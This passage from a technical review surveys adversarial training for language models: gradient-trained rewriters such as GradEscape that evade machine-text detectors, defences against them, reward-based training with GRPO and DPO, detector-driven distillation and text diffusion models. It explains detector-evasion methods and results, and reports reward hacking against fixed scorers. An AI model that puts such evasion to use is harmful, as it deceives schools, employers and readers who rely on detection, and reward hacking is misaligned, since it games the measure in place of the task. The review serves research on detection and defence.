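| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | Old | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 | New | 3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 | New | 10 |

In the first case, the progress made in training disappears when the rewriter has to choose a single word. In the other two, choosing a real word completes a change that training had only partly made, and the final text does better than the mixture did. The second case is riskier, because a mixture with a third of its weight on another word is far from both words. If the detector's response between the two words is not proportional to their weights, the last column could be quite different.

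L_tokens probably explains why mixtures do little harm at the unchanged positions, which make up most of the text. At the changed positions, the method depends on the detector's response being fairly regular between a word and its replacement. This is more likely when the two words have similar embeddings, which the meaning term favours.

### How the rewriter writes after training

A sequence-to-sequence model normally trains by teacher forcing, in which it predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. For a rewriter that should stay close to its input, the input text can supply those tokens. The model can then compute the probabilities for every position at once, and the gradient does not have to pass through a long chain of generation steps. This avoids the bias that builds up over long sequences with Gumbel-softmax, and it needs much less memory.

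The text the rewriter produces after training differs in two ways from what the detector received during training. The decoder has to pick real tokens instead of outputting mixtures, and it predicts each token from its own earlier choices instead of from the original words.

The second difference is that a rewriter making few changes has less exposure bias than a GAN writing from scratch, which has no original text to return to. If the rewriter replaces each word independently with a probability of 1 in 20, the ten words before any given position are all original about 60% of the time.

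Evasion rates are measured on the finished text, so they already reflect any harm these mismatches do. They are better evidence that the mismatches are tolerable than any argument about embeddings.

### The rewriter and the detector need the same vocabulary

The multiplication in the second training step works only if the rewriter's probabilities and the rows of the detector's embedding table refer to the same tokens in the same order. BART has 50,265 tokens and a common version of BERT has 30,522, so a row of BART's probabilities cannot multiply BERT's table. Even if the vocabularies were the same size, the result would be meaningless if token 430 were "different" in one and "harbour" in the other.

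*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, divides this problem into vocabulary mismatch and segmentation mismatch. Vocabulary mismatch means the models have different sets of tokens. Segmentation mismatch means they split the same text in different places, so the fifth token of one may begin in the middle of the fourth token of the other. BART and GPT-2 split Meng and colleagues' example sentence the same way, so reordering the rows of one table would be enough to fix the mismatch between them. BERT splits the sentence differently, which reordering cannot fix.

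Tokenizers can differ even within one family of models. According to *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), Qwen3 represents a full stop followed by two line breaks as one token (number 382), while its successor, Qwen3.5, uses two (numbers 13 and 271).

This problem comes from using mixtures, which have no spelling for the detector's tokenizer to split. It adds to the difficulty with sampling. Reward-based training avoids the tokenizer problem because the detector reads finished text, which it can split again with its own tokenizer.

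Images don't have this problem, because every image model reads pixels. If a detector takes a smaller picture than the generator produces, averaging neighbouring pixels shrinks the picture to fit, and this operation has a simple gradient. Zhao and Stamm could therefore train one generator against several detectors of different designs without translating between them.

Meng and colleagues address the mismatch with what they call a warm start. They start the rewriter from pretrained weights that match the detector's type of model, so that the two share a vocabulary. This means they can't simply choose the model that writes best. BERT, for example, was trained to fill in gaps in a text, while BART was trained to reconstruct whole damaged passages, which is much closer to rewriting.

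There are other ways to connect two vocabularies. Tejaswi and colleagues ignored the tokens that their two models did not share, and the gradient still helped. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) gives a model a new vocabulary without retraining it, by building each new token's embedding from the embeddings of a few tokens the vocabularies share. The method is meant to let language models work together and has no connection with detectors. A vocabulary mismatch adds work and somewhat reduces quality, but it does not prevent gradient training.

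### Results against open detectors

Meng and colleagues tested GradEscape on four datasets, against detectors built on three widely used language models. Before any rewriting, fewer than 2% of the machine texts passed as human. GradEscape made few changes to the text and outperformed four earlier evasion methods in various settings. One of those methods was a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as GradEscape's 139 million.

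The difference in size suggests that evasion depends on training against the detector, not on general skill at paraphrasing. A general paraphraser has no information about which features the detector relies on, so it changes many words that the detector ignores and may keep or add words that mark the text as machine-written. In their study of DIPPER, Shill and Nandi conclude that "incidental" paraphrasing no longer hides machine text from most detectors, but they cite several studies in which rewriters built for evasion still succeed.

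Results differed between datasets, partly because the detectors differed. On news, the detector had a high false positive rate, so rewritten articles had to pass a test that one in seven real articles failed. On the question-answering dataset, the detector accepted nearly anything a person might write. The difference in style between human and machine text also depends on how each dataset was collected. For instance, people who answer questions online write more casually and briefly than a chatbot, while news articles follow conventions that a language model can copy closely.

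The attack also carried over, less reliably, to detectors whose internals were hidden.

These results show that the image method can work for text with a small model and an approximate gradient. They are hard to compare with Zhao and Stamm's success rates on images, because the quality of a rewritten text depends on how well the closeness terms measure what a reader cares about.

### Defences and their costs

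Meng and colleagues' main proposal is to paraphrase every text before it reaches the detector, and also to train the detector on paraphrased texts. Paraphrasing rewrites the passages that GradEscape had adjusted and brings human and machine texts closer to a common style, so the detector has to learn something other than the original disparity. With this defense, evasion rates mostly stayed below 10% to 20%.

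But the detector also loses information it needs, and on one dataset its accuracy fell from 0.917 to 0.609. If half the texts in that test were human-written and the detector missed no more than a fifth of the machine-written ones, it must have flagged at least 58% of the human-written ones, which is too many for most schools or employers to use it, however hard it was to evade.

Shill and Nandi found the same drawback in a smaller test. They took 100 human and 100 machine texts, made five paraphrases of each, and scored the paraphrases with the detector Fast-DetectGPT. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, which reduced the gap between them from 4.80 to 1.18. AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. On machine texts that had already been through a paraphrasing attack, where the defence was supposed to help, AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.77. The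 AUC of a simpler detector fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

They attribute this to a paraphrase reflecting the paraphraser more than the original writer. Unlike the detectors of Meng and colleagues, theirs had not been trained on paraphrases, which may explain why there was no benefit at all. Accuracy fell in both studies, and this loss is probably hard to avoid.

Adversarial training retrains the detector on rewritten examples. After Meng and colleagues did this, the evasion rate was 0.110 for the rewriter that had supplied the examples and 0.712 for another one. The detector seems to have learned patterns specific to one rewriter. Adversarial training generalised more widely for Cao and colleagues' image detectors, which got better at detecting images from many, though not all, generators.

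Ordinary paraphrases are much easier to defend against. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), detectors trained only on unaltered text did substantially worse on paraphrased text. Training on texts paraphrased once kept performance up even on texts paraphrased twice, and training on the twice-paraphrased texts added little. A general paraphraser treats every text in much the same way and does not respond to the detector. A rewriter, however, can be trained again on the new detector's gradient, and the defender would then have to collect new examples and retrain, using more computing each time.

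A third option is an ensemble, which combines several detectors so that a text has to pass more than one. This helps most when the detectors fail in different ways, and Shill and Nandi's results suggest that text detectors often do. At a 1% false-positive rate, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. The share caught by a trained classifier based on the language model RoBERTa fell only from 23% to 17%. But that classifier caught few texts even before the words were replaced, so adding it to Binoculars would recover only part of the loss.

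An ensemble also takes more computation, and its designer has to decide how many votes are needed to flag a text. If three detectors each flag 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, requiring only one vote would flag about 3% of human texts. Requiring two votes lowers that to 0.03%, but a rewriter then has to fool only two of the three detectors. Text detectors in an ensemble can use different tokenizers, in which case a single row of the rewriter's probabilities cannot multiply all their embedding tables. This is an advantage against gradient training that image detectors lack.

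## Using the detector's score as a reward

If training uses only the detector's score, the generator and detector can use different tokenizers. The generator writes several finished texts, the detector scores each one, and training makes the texts with better scores more likely. No gradient passes through the text or the detector. This method is based on REINFORCE, and developers now routinely train large language models with descendants of that rule.

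### From scores to updates

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *RealGen* used for images, compares texts written for the same prompt. If R_i is the score of text i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the score is the detector's probability that a person wrote the text, and the generator writes four texts. The mean of their scores is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

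| Text | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.67 |

Training raises the log-probability of every token in text 4 with a weight of 1.67 and lowers that of every token in the other three texts. Scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.09 would give the same advantages, so a detector that rejects almost everything can still provide a useful signal. But if all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. Equal scores are common when a detector returns only a label. If 2% of texts pass, for example, only 15% of groups of eight will contain one that passes.

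*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes two restraints that GRPO adds. Clipping stops a batch from changing a token's probability by more than a fixed ratio. A second restraint penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as a baseline. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO can require four models in memory at once. GRPO doesn't need the extra network because it gets its baseline from the group.

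Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns scores into pairs. From the four texts above, a developer could take text 4 as the preferred one, y⁺, and text 1 as the rejected one, y⁻. The loss is

−log σ(β log[q(y⁺)/q_ref(y⁺)] − β log[q(y⁻)/q_ref(y⁻)])

Here q is a text's probability under the generator, q_ref is its probability under the reference model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The two models start out identical, so the loss begins at log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred text 20 times as probable and the rejected one a fifth as probable. The loss then falls to 0.49, and the weight on the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.39. A pair therefore has less effect on training as the generator learns it.

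DPO normally works with texts collected before training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the detector has to score each text only once. DPO also ignores how far apart the two scores in a pair are, so a pair scored 0.52 and 0.48 counts as much as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1. GRPO uses the size of the differences and keeps sampling new texts from the current generator, which takes many more calls to the detector.

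### Reward hacking with a fixed detector

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the developer wanted the score to measure. The rewriter that added the word "game" to hundreds of reviews was trained through a classifier's gradient, but a generator trained on the score without the gradient can also hack its reward. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the generator close to a model that already writes well. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the text becomes less coherent without it.

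A detector's score also leaves out most of what makes a text useful. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, measured the effect of this omission using PUPPET, a method that raises the score to make the generator's text easier to detect. A company could then recognise its published model's output without a watermark (a statistical signal hidden in the choice of words).

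In PUPPET, the generator writes five responses to each prompt. A detector estimates the probability that each response is machine-made, and a separate measure scores how well the response does the task. PUPPET standardises both scores within the group, averages them, and uses the best and worst responses as a DPO pair. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. KGW is a widely used watermark. Quality is the overlap with human-written references for the first two tasks, and a language model's rating from 0 to 9 for essays.

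| Task | Caught at 1% false positives: original | With KGW | With PUPPET | Quality: original | With KGW | With PUPPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 82.5% | 89.8% | 100.0% | 22.9 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| Summarising news | 58.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 26.5 | 26.6 | 28.0 |
| Writing essays | 10.5% | 99.0% | 84.5% | 6.77 | 6.75 | 7.19 |

When Saito and colleagues rewarded only the detector's score, AUC rose by up to 12.9 percentage points, but quality fell by up to 1.5 points of overlap and 0.3 points of essay rating. Combining the detector's score with the quality measures in the reward kept at least 95% of the gain in detection while improving quality. Part of that improvement may be specific to these measures, because the study used them in both training and evaluation.

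The method needed only 1,000 training examples to reach an AUC of 100% on question answering, and a training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. A score with no gradient can therefore change a large model's output quickly, at least when the goal is to make the output easier to detect. The gains were mostly specific to the detector used in training. Models became easier for the MAGE detector to catch when trained with MAGE, but slightly harder for it to catch when trained with the OpenAI detector.

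Ranganath and Ramesh reported in 2026 that a paraphraser trained with a reward cut the mean detection rate across four open detectors to about 2% at a 1% false positive rate.

### A discriminator that keeps learning

One remedy for reward hacking is to retrain the scorer on the generator's latest output. *RADAR*, a 2023 paper unrelated to the fake-news paper of the same name, did this to build a better detector. It used PPO to train a paraphraser, with the detector's prediction as the reward, and trained the detector on human text, machine text and the paraphraser's output. It alternated between training the two networks until their losses settled. On text paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training, the detector's AUC was 31.64% higher than the best existing detector's.

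*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the generator instead. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a small "student" model to respond like a larger "teacher" when only the teacher's text is available. The usual approach is to imitate the teacher through maximum likelihood training on its responses. GAD adds a discriminator that compares the student's responses with the teacher's.

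The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a single score, D, for a whole response. The two models play a minimax game:

max over G, min over D: E[−log σ(D(y_t) − D(G(x)))]

Here x is a prompt, y_t is the teacher's response and G(x) is the student's. If the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's scores 0.5, the quantity in brackets is 0.20, and it rises to 0.69 when the scores are equal. Training pushes the discriminator to widen the gap between the two scores and the student to close it. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the discriminator doesn't need to score responses to easy and hard prompts on a common scale. This loss worked better than the original GAN's, which uses separate real-or-fake judgements. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with this loss and 47.9 with the original.

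GRPO trains the student with D(G(x)) as the reward and eight responses per prompt. In a warm-up pass through the data, the student learns to imitate the teacher, and the discriminator learns to tell their responses apart. Adversarial training then runs for two more passes. For a student with 7 billion parameters, leaving out the student's warm-up lowered the final score from 50.8 to 49.7, and leaving out the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from imitation alone. Ye, Dong and colleagues attribute both results to a mismatch between the two models. A discriminator twice the student's size didn't help.

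The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. To evaluate the students, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each of 500 other prompts, then rated that answer and the student's. The table gives the student's share of the combined rating as a percentage, so 50 means the two got equal ratings. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Imitation | GAD |
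|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Every student scored higher with GAD than with imitation, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The gap was often larger on three sets of prompts from other sources, where imitation sometimes made the students worse. Human judges also preferred responses from the GAD-trained students in most comparisons.

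The largest student scored higher than its teacher, which resemblance to the teacher cannot explain. Length may be part of the reason, because language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers. That student's answers averaged 322 tokens before training, 319 after imitation and 439 after GAD, while the teacher's averaged 329. Ye, Dong and colleagues also picked the version of each student that GPT-4o rated highest, among those with answers of acceptable length. The human judgements make it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact, but some of it may be.

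### What happened when the discriminator stopped learning

Ye, Dong and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They first trained the student by imitation, then trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's responses. They then froze the discriminator and used its score as the reward. After about 300 training steps, the student's answers had grown far too long, reaching 1,300 tokens, and no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for the whole run of roughly 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

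The frozen discriminator had learned to distinguish the teacher from one particular version of the student. Greater length may have been a weak sign of the teacher, since students trained to imitate it wrote slightly shorter answers. Once the student's answers grew longer than the teacher's, a discriminator that was still learning could have started to give them lower scores, but the frozen one could not. Goodfellow's tutorial describes this case, in which the generator adapts fully to a fixed discriminator.

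PUPPET also used a frozen scorer and did not collapse. Its DPO pairs came from the original model, so training could not reward the generator for writing new texts that exploited the detector. The generator also had to satisfy a second score. Either difference could explain why it did not collapse, and no experiment has separated their effects.

### Remembering the student's earlier responses

A discriminator that trains only on the latest responses may also fail to penalise a mistake that returns after the student has stopped making it for a while, because the mistake has disappeared from the discriminator's training data. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, therefore kept a pool of recent comparisons between teacher and student, and drew half of each discriminator batch from this pool and half from new responses.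 The student still learned only from new responses.

They proved that the best possible score for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = log[τ(y|x) / q(y|x)] + c(x)

where τ is the teacher's probability of giving that response, q is its probability among the student responses in the discriminator's training data, and c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Suppose there are only two possible responses. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The scores are log 4 for A and −log 4 for B, a gap of 2.77. If the pool contains the two responses in equal numbers, mixing it half and half with new responses makes q 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. The gap shrinks to 2.01, so one unusual batch of responses has less effect on the reward.

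In this small example, the change would not affect GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap. Ma and colleagues point out that the pool matters only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three kinds of response.

The formula also shows which errors GAD corrects. As noted for text GANs, REINFORCE with a reward of p_data/p_g is, on average, maximum likelihood training. GAD's reward is the logarithm of that ratio. If the discriminator is optimal at every step, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the student minimises the average of log(q/τ) over its own responses, which is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one maximum likelihood minimises. GAD's reward therefore mainly penalises the student for giving responses that the teacher would not, whereas maximum likelihood mainly penalises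 it for missing responses that the teacher would give.

A small model may do better with the second kind of training, because it cannot reproduce everything its teacher writes. Ye, Dong and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example in which the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could represent only one. Imitation spread the student's probability over all the peaks and the gaps between them, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could reach. GAD probably reduces diversity as a result, an overlooked problem that Caccia and colleagues found in early text GANs. The evaluation of GAD covered quality and length but not diversity.

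When the student matches the teacher exactly, the ratio is 1 for every response, so every response gets the same reward. But a fixed detector still rewards some texts more than others even if the generator writes exactly as people do.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with GAD on two students and four sets of prompts, with three language models as judges. Average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher with the pool, which did better in all 24 comparisons, though these share prompts and so are not independent. In a single pair of runs with 748 updates each, they also counted how often the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below 50%, meaning it scored the student above the teacher more often than not. This happened six times with GAD and once with the pool.

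In their results, GAD beat imitation on average under every judge, but its advantage for the Qwen student ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the judge.

*TAD* (2026) extends the method beyond chatbots, using a discriminator's score as the reward for a robot's control model. The model learns from recordings of a teacher, and its actions also change what the robot observes next.

### Doing without the discriminator

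GAD's gains may not require a discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected one set of responses from the untrained student and paired each with the teacher's response to the same prompt. After a short imitation stage, it ran DPO with the teacher's response as the preferred one. Across four students and four sets of prompts, this matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Training took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory. *SODA* took GAD's scores from the original GAD paper, so small differences between the two set-ups could account for some of the 0.9 points, but they could hardly explain the difference in training time and memory.

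DPO has nearly the same loss as GAD's discriminator, with β log(q/q_ref) in place of D, so the student in effect serves as its own discriminator. The theorem of Ma and colleagues implies that if β were 1 and training skipped the imitation stage, the student would minimize this loss by matching the teacher's distribution. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues similarly argue that a language model's probabilities can absorb a discriminator, which leaves a separate one with little to add.

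Chen and colleagues also tried refreshing the student's responses during training, and the scores fell. The smallest Qwen student scored 49.2 with the original responses, 48.5 after a refresh at step 100 and 47.8 after one at step 200. They suggest that the improved student's responses were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so it learned less from the pairs. For the same reason, they expect the method to work less well for large students, and they tested none above 8 billion parameters. GAD does not rely on the teacher's response always being better, so it may keep an advantage with large students.

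### Reward or gradient

The table compares a score used as a reward with a detector's gradient passed back through a relaxation or a straight-through estimator.

| | Score as reward | Detector's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the detector | Its outputs | Its weights |
| Tokenizers | Can differ | Must match, or need a bridge between them |
| Information from one text | One number | A predicted effect for every possible token at every position |
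| Main source of error | Noise | Bias |
| Main cost | Writing and scoring many texts | A backward pass through the detector and often through each generation step |

For a text of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a single backward pass estimates how each of 15 million possible token choices would change the detector's score. These estimates are linear approximations of the effect of swapping one token for another, and many will be wrong. GRPO gets only eight scores from a group of eight texts, but they are the detector's actual scores for those texts.

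*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) compared the two approaches by training a language model with 4 billion parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier with the same vocabulary supplied either a score or a gradient. Each method trained for 250 steps on continuations of up to 64 tokens.

| Method | Final reward | Spread of the gradients | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.510 | Not given | 1.5 hours |
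| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |

Training with the classifier's gradient worked clearly better than REINFORCE, but only when the forward pass used real tokens. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with their text GAN, which did better with REINFORCE than with the straight-through estimator. One difference is that Nel froze the classifier and started from a pretrained model.

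The test put reward-based training at some disadvantage. REINFORCE used one response per prompt and a moving average as its baseline, and Nel did not test GRPO. In 250 steps, REINFORCE barely moved the model from its starting point, while the winning method moved it much further. REINFORCE could have taken twice as many steps in the time the gradient methods needed. Nel measured success with the same classifier used in training, so part of the winning method's higher reward could be reward hacking.

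Tejaswi and colleagues did compare their gradient-guided method with a version of GRPO. Their method did better per training step but usually not in running time. Neither study used a detector of machine-generated text. The two studies' results suggest that using a gradient achieves more per step, but that this advantage shrinks or disappears when methods are compared by computing time.

### Using the gradient to share out the reward

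Like REINFORCE, GRPO gives every token in a text the same weight. SeqGAN's rollouts avoided this by scoring completions of each partial text. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a modern version of this idea on reasoning problems, across 1,668 training runs. The completions used for scoring made up 91% of the tokens generated. The method was ahead of plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But it finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both had generated the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind after the same training time.

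A gradient provides the same information with less computation. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to judge whether a response is good or bad, and the gradient only to divide the credit among its tokens. One backward pass through a frozen reward model gives the straight-through gradient at each position. The method then calculates whether GRPO's planned change to each token would raise the predicted reward. If it would, the token gets more weight, up to four times the average. Otherwise it gets less, so that the average weight stays at 1.

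In one training example, the prompt was a question about the "Greek Empire", and the response included the correction "or more accurately, Ancient Greece". The response had a high reward, and the word "accurately" received much of the credit.

The method beat GRPO on average in all four settings that Hu and colleagues tried, and took 5.7% to 9.1% more computing time. On a common test in which a language model compares responses with reference answers, one model's win rate rose from 37.4% to 49.6%, while a second model, which was already well trained, improved only from 72.8% to 73.7%. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response reduced the first model's win rate to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so the gradient had identified useful positions. *Grad2Reward* (2026) similarly converts the gradient of a language model acting as a judge into a reward for each token.

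Errors in the gradient do less harm in these hybrids than in a full relaxation, because a wrong prediction can assign credit to the wrong parts of a response but cannot make a bad response count as a good one. The hybrids still need the reward model's weights and a matching tokenizer. A detector should work in place of the reward model, since both are classifiers that read finished text.

### Why rewards work better now than they did for SeqGAN

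SeqGAN and GAD have the same basic design, but SeqGAN was delicate to train and did no better than maximum likelihood, while GAD trains stably and does slightly better.

The best-supported explanation is that generators now start from strong pretrained models. Ahmadian and colleagues note that most reports of REINFORCE failing on text came from models with random or weak starting weights. A strong model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, which reduces the noise. REINFORCE multiplies the score by a vector whose average squared length is 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. This average is 0.99 when 100 tokens are equally likely and 0.02 when one token has a probability of 0.99.

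The experiments fit this account. PPO has a setting that reduces noise by adding bias, and the reward was highest when that setting left the most noise and added the least bias. Simple policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. These tests used frozen reward models trained on human preferences, so they show that noise has become manageable, but they don't show the same for adversarial training.

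In the ColdGAN experiments, even the pretrained T5-small got worse unless training used cautious sampling, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. GAD samples at a temperature of 0.8, which may help for the same reason.

Baselines and batches have also improved. A group of responses to the same prompt provides a reasonable baseline and requires almost no computation beyond the sampling. GAD's batches contain 256 prompts with eight responses each, or 2,048 texts per update. Of the techniques de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used, large batches had also helped most. Nobody has removed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes to GAD's stability is conjecture.

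The task has also become easier, because SeqGAN's discriminator was used to help train a weak model to write, while GAD's only has to move a fluent model towards the style and habits of one teacher. The teacher's responses are probably also more uniform than text by many people, which would make them easier to match. Even so, GAD's gain over imitation is only about a point, similar to ColdGAN's gain over maximum likelihood, although the two are measured on different scales.

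## Diffusion language models and losses from a discriminator

In image generation, adversarial losses now mainly help compress slow diffusion models into fast ones. Text diffusion models are also slow, and since 2025 researchers have been adapting the image methods to them. Some text diffusion models represent text as continuous vectors until the last step, which could let a discriminator's gradient reach the generator without obstruction.

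### Writing a whole passage in steps

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a whole passage that contains no information and refines all of it over several steps, each of which takes one run of the network.

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, the network uses the current passage to give every token in the vocabulary a probability at each blank. The program then fills some of the blanks by sampling, and those tokens stay in place. If the schedule calls for a quarter of the passage to be filled before a step and half after it, each remaining blank has a 1/3 chance of being filled in that step. Developers train the network to predict randomly hidden tokens in real text.

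A continuous diffusion model replaces each token with its embedding and adds random noise. The network learns to recover the original text from the noisy vectors. To generate text, it starts from pure noise, removes some of it at each step, and converts the vectors into tokens at the end.

Masked models need many steps because they choose the tokens within a step independently of one another. *Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two coins that always land the same way. A model that outputs both coins in one step can at best give each a 50% chance of heads, so they disagree half the time. With two steps, it can sample the first coin and then set the second to match. Text has many such links, like the one between "San" and "Francisco", so good results can take hundreds of steps. Distillation can reduce this to a few steps, as it does for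 images.

### A discriminator that reads noisy embeddings

*DLM-One* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) follows the image method most closely. Its student model turns random noise into the embeddings of a complete sentence in a single pass. Training adds noise to these embeddings and to those of real sentences, and a discriminator learns to tell the two apart. The discriminator's gradient passes through the embeddings to the student's weights, without a token-selection step in between. The added noise probably stops the discriminator from recognising generated text by its small deviations from real embeddings, which may be a weakness of Kumar and Tsvetkov's GAN.

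The discriminator here supplements a main loss that compares the student with a slower teacher and uses no real text. With the main loss alone, students eventually repeated the same token or filled the sentence with padding, the token that marks unused space. Padding is common in the teacher's training data, so the teacher treats it as normal text. A discriminator that is also trained on real sentences can learn to reject a sentence made only of padding.

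The teacher takes 2,000 steps and about 15 seconds per sentence, while the student takes one step and 0.03 seconds. In the table, diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across a model's outputs.

| Task | BLEU, teacher | BLEU, student | Diversity, teacher | Diversity, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing questions | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Writing questions | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
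| Simplifying sentences | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The student kept nearly all of the quality but lost much of the diversity. Part of this drop came from a second stage of training, which raised BLEU on paraphrasing from 0.147 to 0.179 and lowered diversity from 0.78 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues consider this a good trade for most users.

### A discriminator's score for masked text

A masked model chooses tokens at every step, so the gradient is blocked as in an ordinary language model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, therefore used the discriminator's score as a reward. Their method, DiDi-Instruct, repeats four operations:

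1. The student and the teacher each write a passage, starting from blanks.
2. The program hides the same share of tokens in both passages.
3. The discriminator estimates, at each blank, the probability D that the student wrote the passage, and trains on the correct answer.
4. The average of log(D/(1 − D)) over the blanks becomes a penalty, and a policy gradient makes passages with high penalties less likely.

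The penalty is 1.39 if D is 0.8 at every blank, and zero if the discriminator cannot distinguish the passages. As in GRPO, the method standardises these values within each batch to reduce noise.

The student and teacher each had 169 million parameters, and distillation took about an hour on one GPU. The evaluation measured the generated text's perplexity under GPT-2 Large and the text's entropy, which is low when a passage keeps using the same few tokens.

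| Model | Steps | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1,024 | 38.5 | 5.22 |
| Student | 8 | 62.2 | 5.17 |
| Student | 16 | 38.2 | 5.21 |
| Student | 128 | 18.4 | 5.15 |

The student matched its teacher with 1/64 of the steps and almost the same entropy, though the passages it generated in eight steps were repetitive. At equal perplexity, it generated text 13 times as fast as an ordinary language model of the same size.

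Zheng and colleagues use the discriminator's gradient only when the trained student generates text. In the early steps, the gradient adjusts the student's scores for each possible token. In the later steps, the program draws several candidate passages and uses the discriminator to choose among them. This guidance lowered perplexity from 88.3 to 62.2 with eight steps, but barely changed it with 128 steps.

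### Why students collapse, and a way to avoid it

A student that has to output both linked coins in one step can let them disagree half the time or always output two heads. If it always outputs two heads, every sample looks right, but half of the possibilities are lost. An earlier distillation method, SDTT, trains the student to predict in one step what the teacher would predict after several, then repeats the process with the student as the new teacher. Hoogeboom and colleagues argue that SDTT gains its speed by dropping possibilities, like the student that always outputs two heads.

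Perplexity can hide this kind of collapse, because a text that repeats "hahaha" has a perplexity close to 1, the best possible value. Hoogeboom and colleagues therefore measured how differently GPT-2's weights would change if it trained on the generated text instead of on real text. This difference is zero if the generated and real text have the same distribution. For SDTT, it rose from 0.293 to 0.340 when a further round of distillation cut the number of steps from 64 to 32.

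A random input lets the student make the coins agree while keeping both outcomes possible. If the input decides between heads and tails, the network can make both coins almost certain to match it. The random input z of an image GAN has the same role, but a masked model always starts from the same row of blanks. Hoogeboom and colleagues added random noise to the student's input in their method, Discrete Moment Matching Distillation (D-MMD). In a test on small images made of discrete tokens, the noise improved a four-step student's Fréchet distance from 151 to 22.3.

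The students also became more certain about each token when they had fewer steps. This certainty is the condition under which Zhu and colleagues' image generators could train on mixtures of embeddings. Text generators therefore don't need spread-out probabilities, since a network can get its variety from a random input instead.

D-MMD has no discriminator that labels text as real or generated. It trains an auxiliary network to predict the student's tokens from partly hidden student text, and compares its predictions with those of the frozen teacher. At each position the student minimises

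−Σ p_c (log t_c − log a_c)

where p_c, t_c and a_c are the probabilities that the student, the teacher and the auxiliary network give to token c. If the teacher gives "Francisco" 0.6 and the auxiliary network gives it 0.3, the bracket is 0.69, and training pushes the student towards "Francisco". The auxiliary network then learns the student's new habits, so the two still train against each other as in a GAN.

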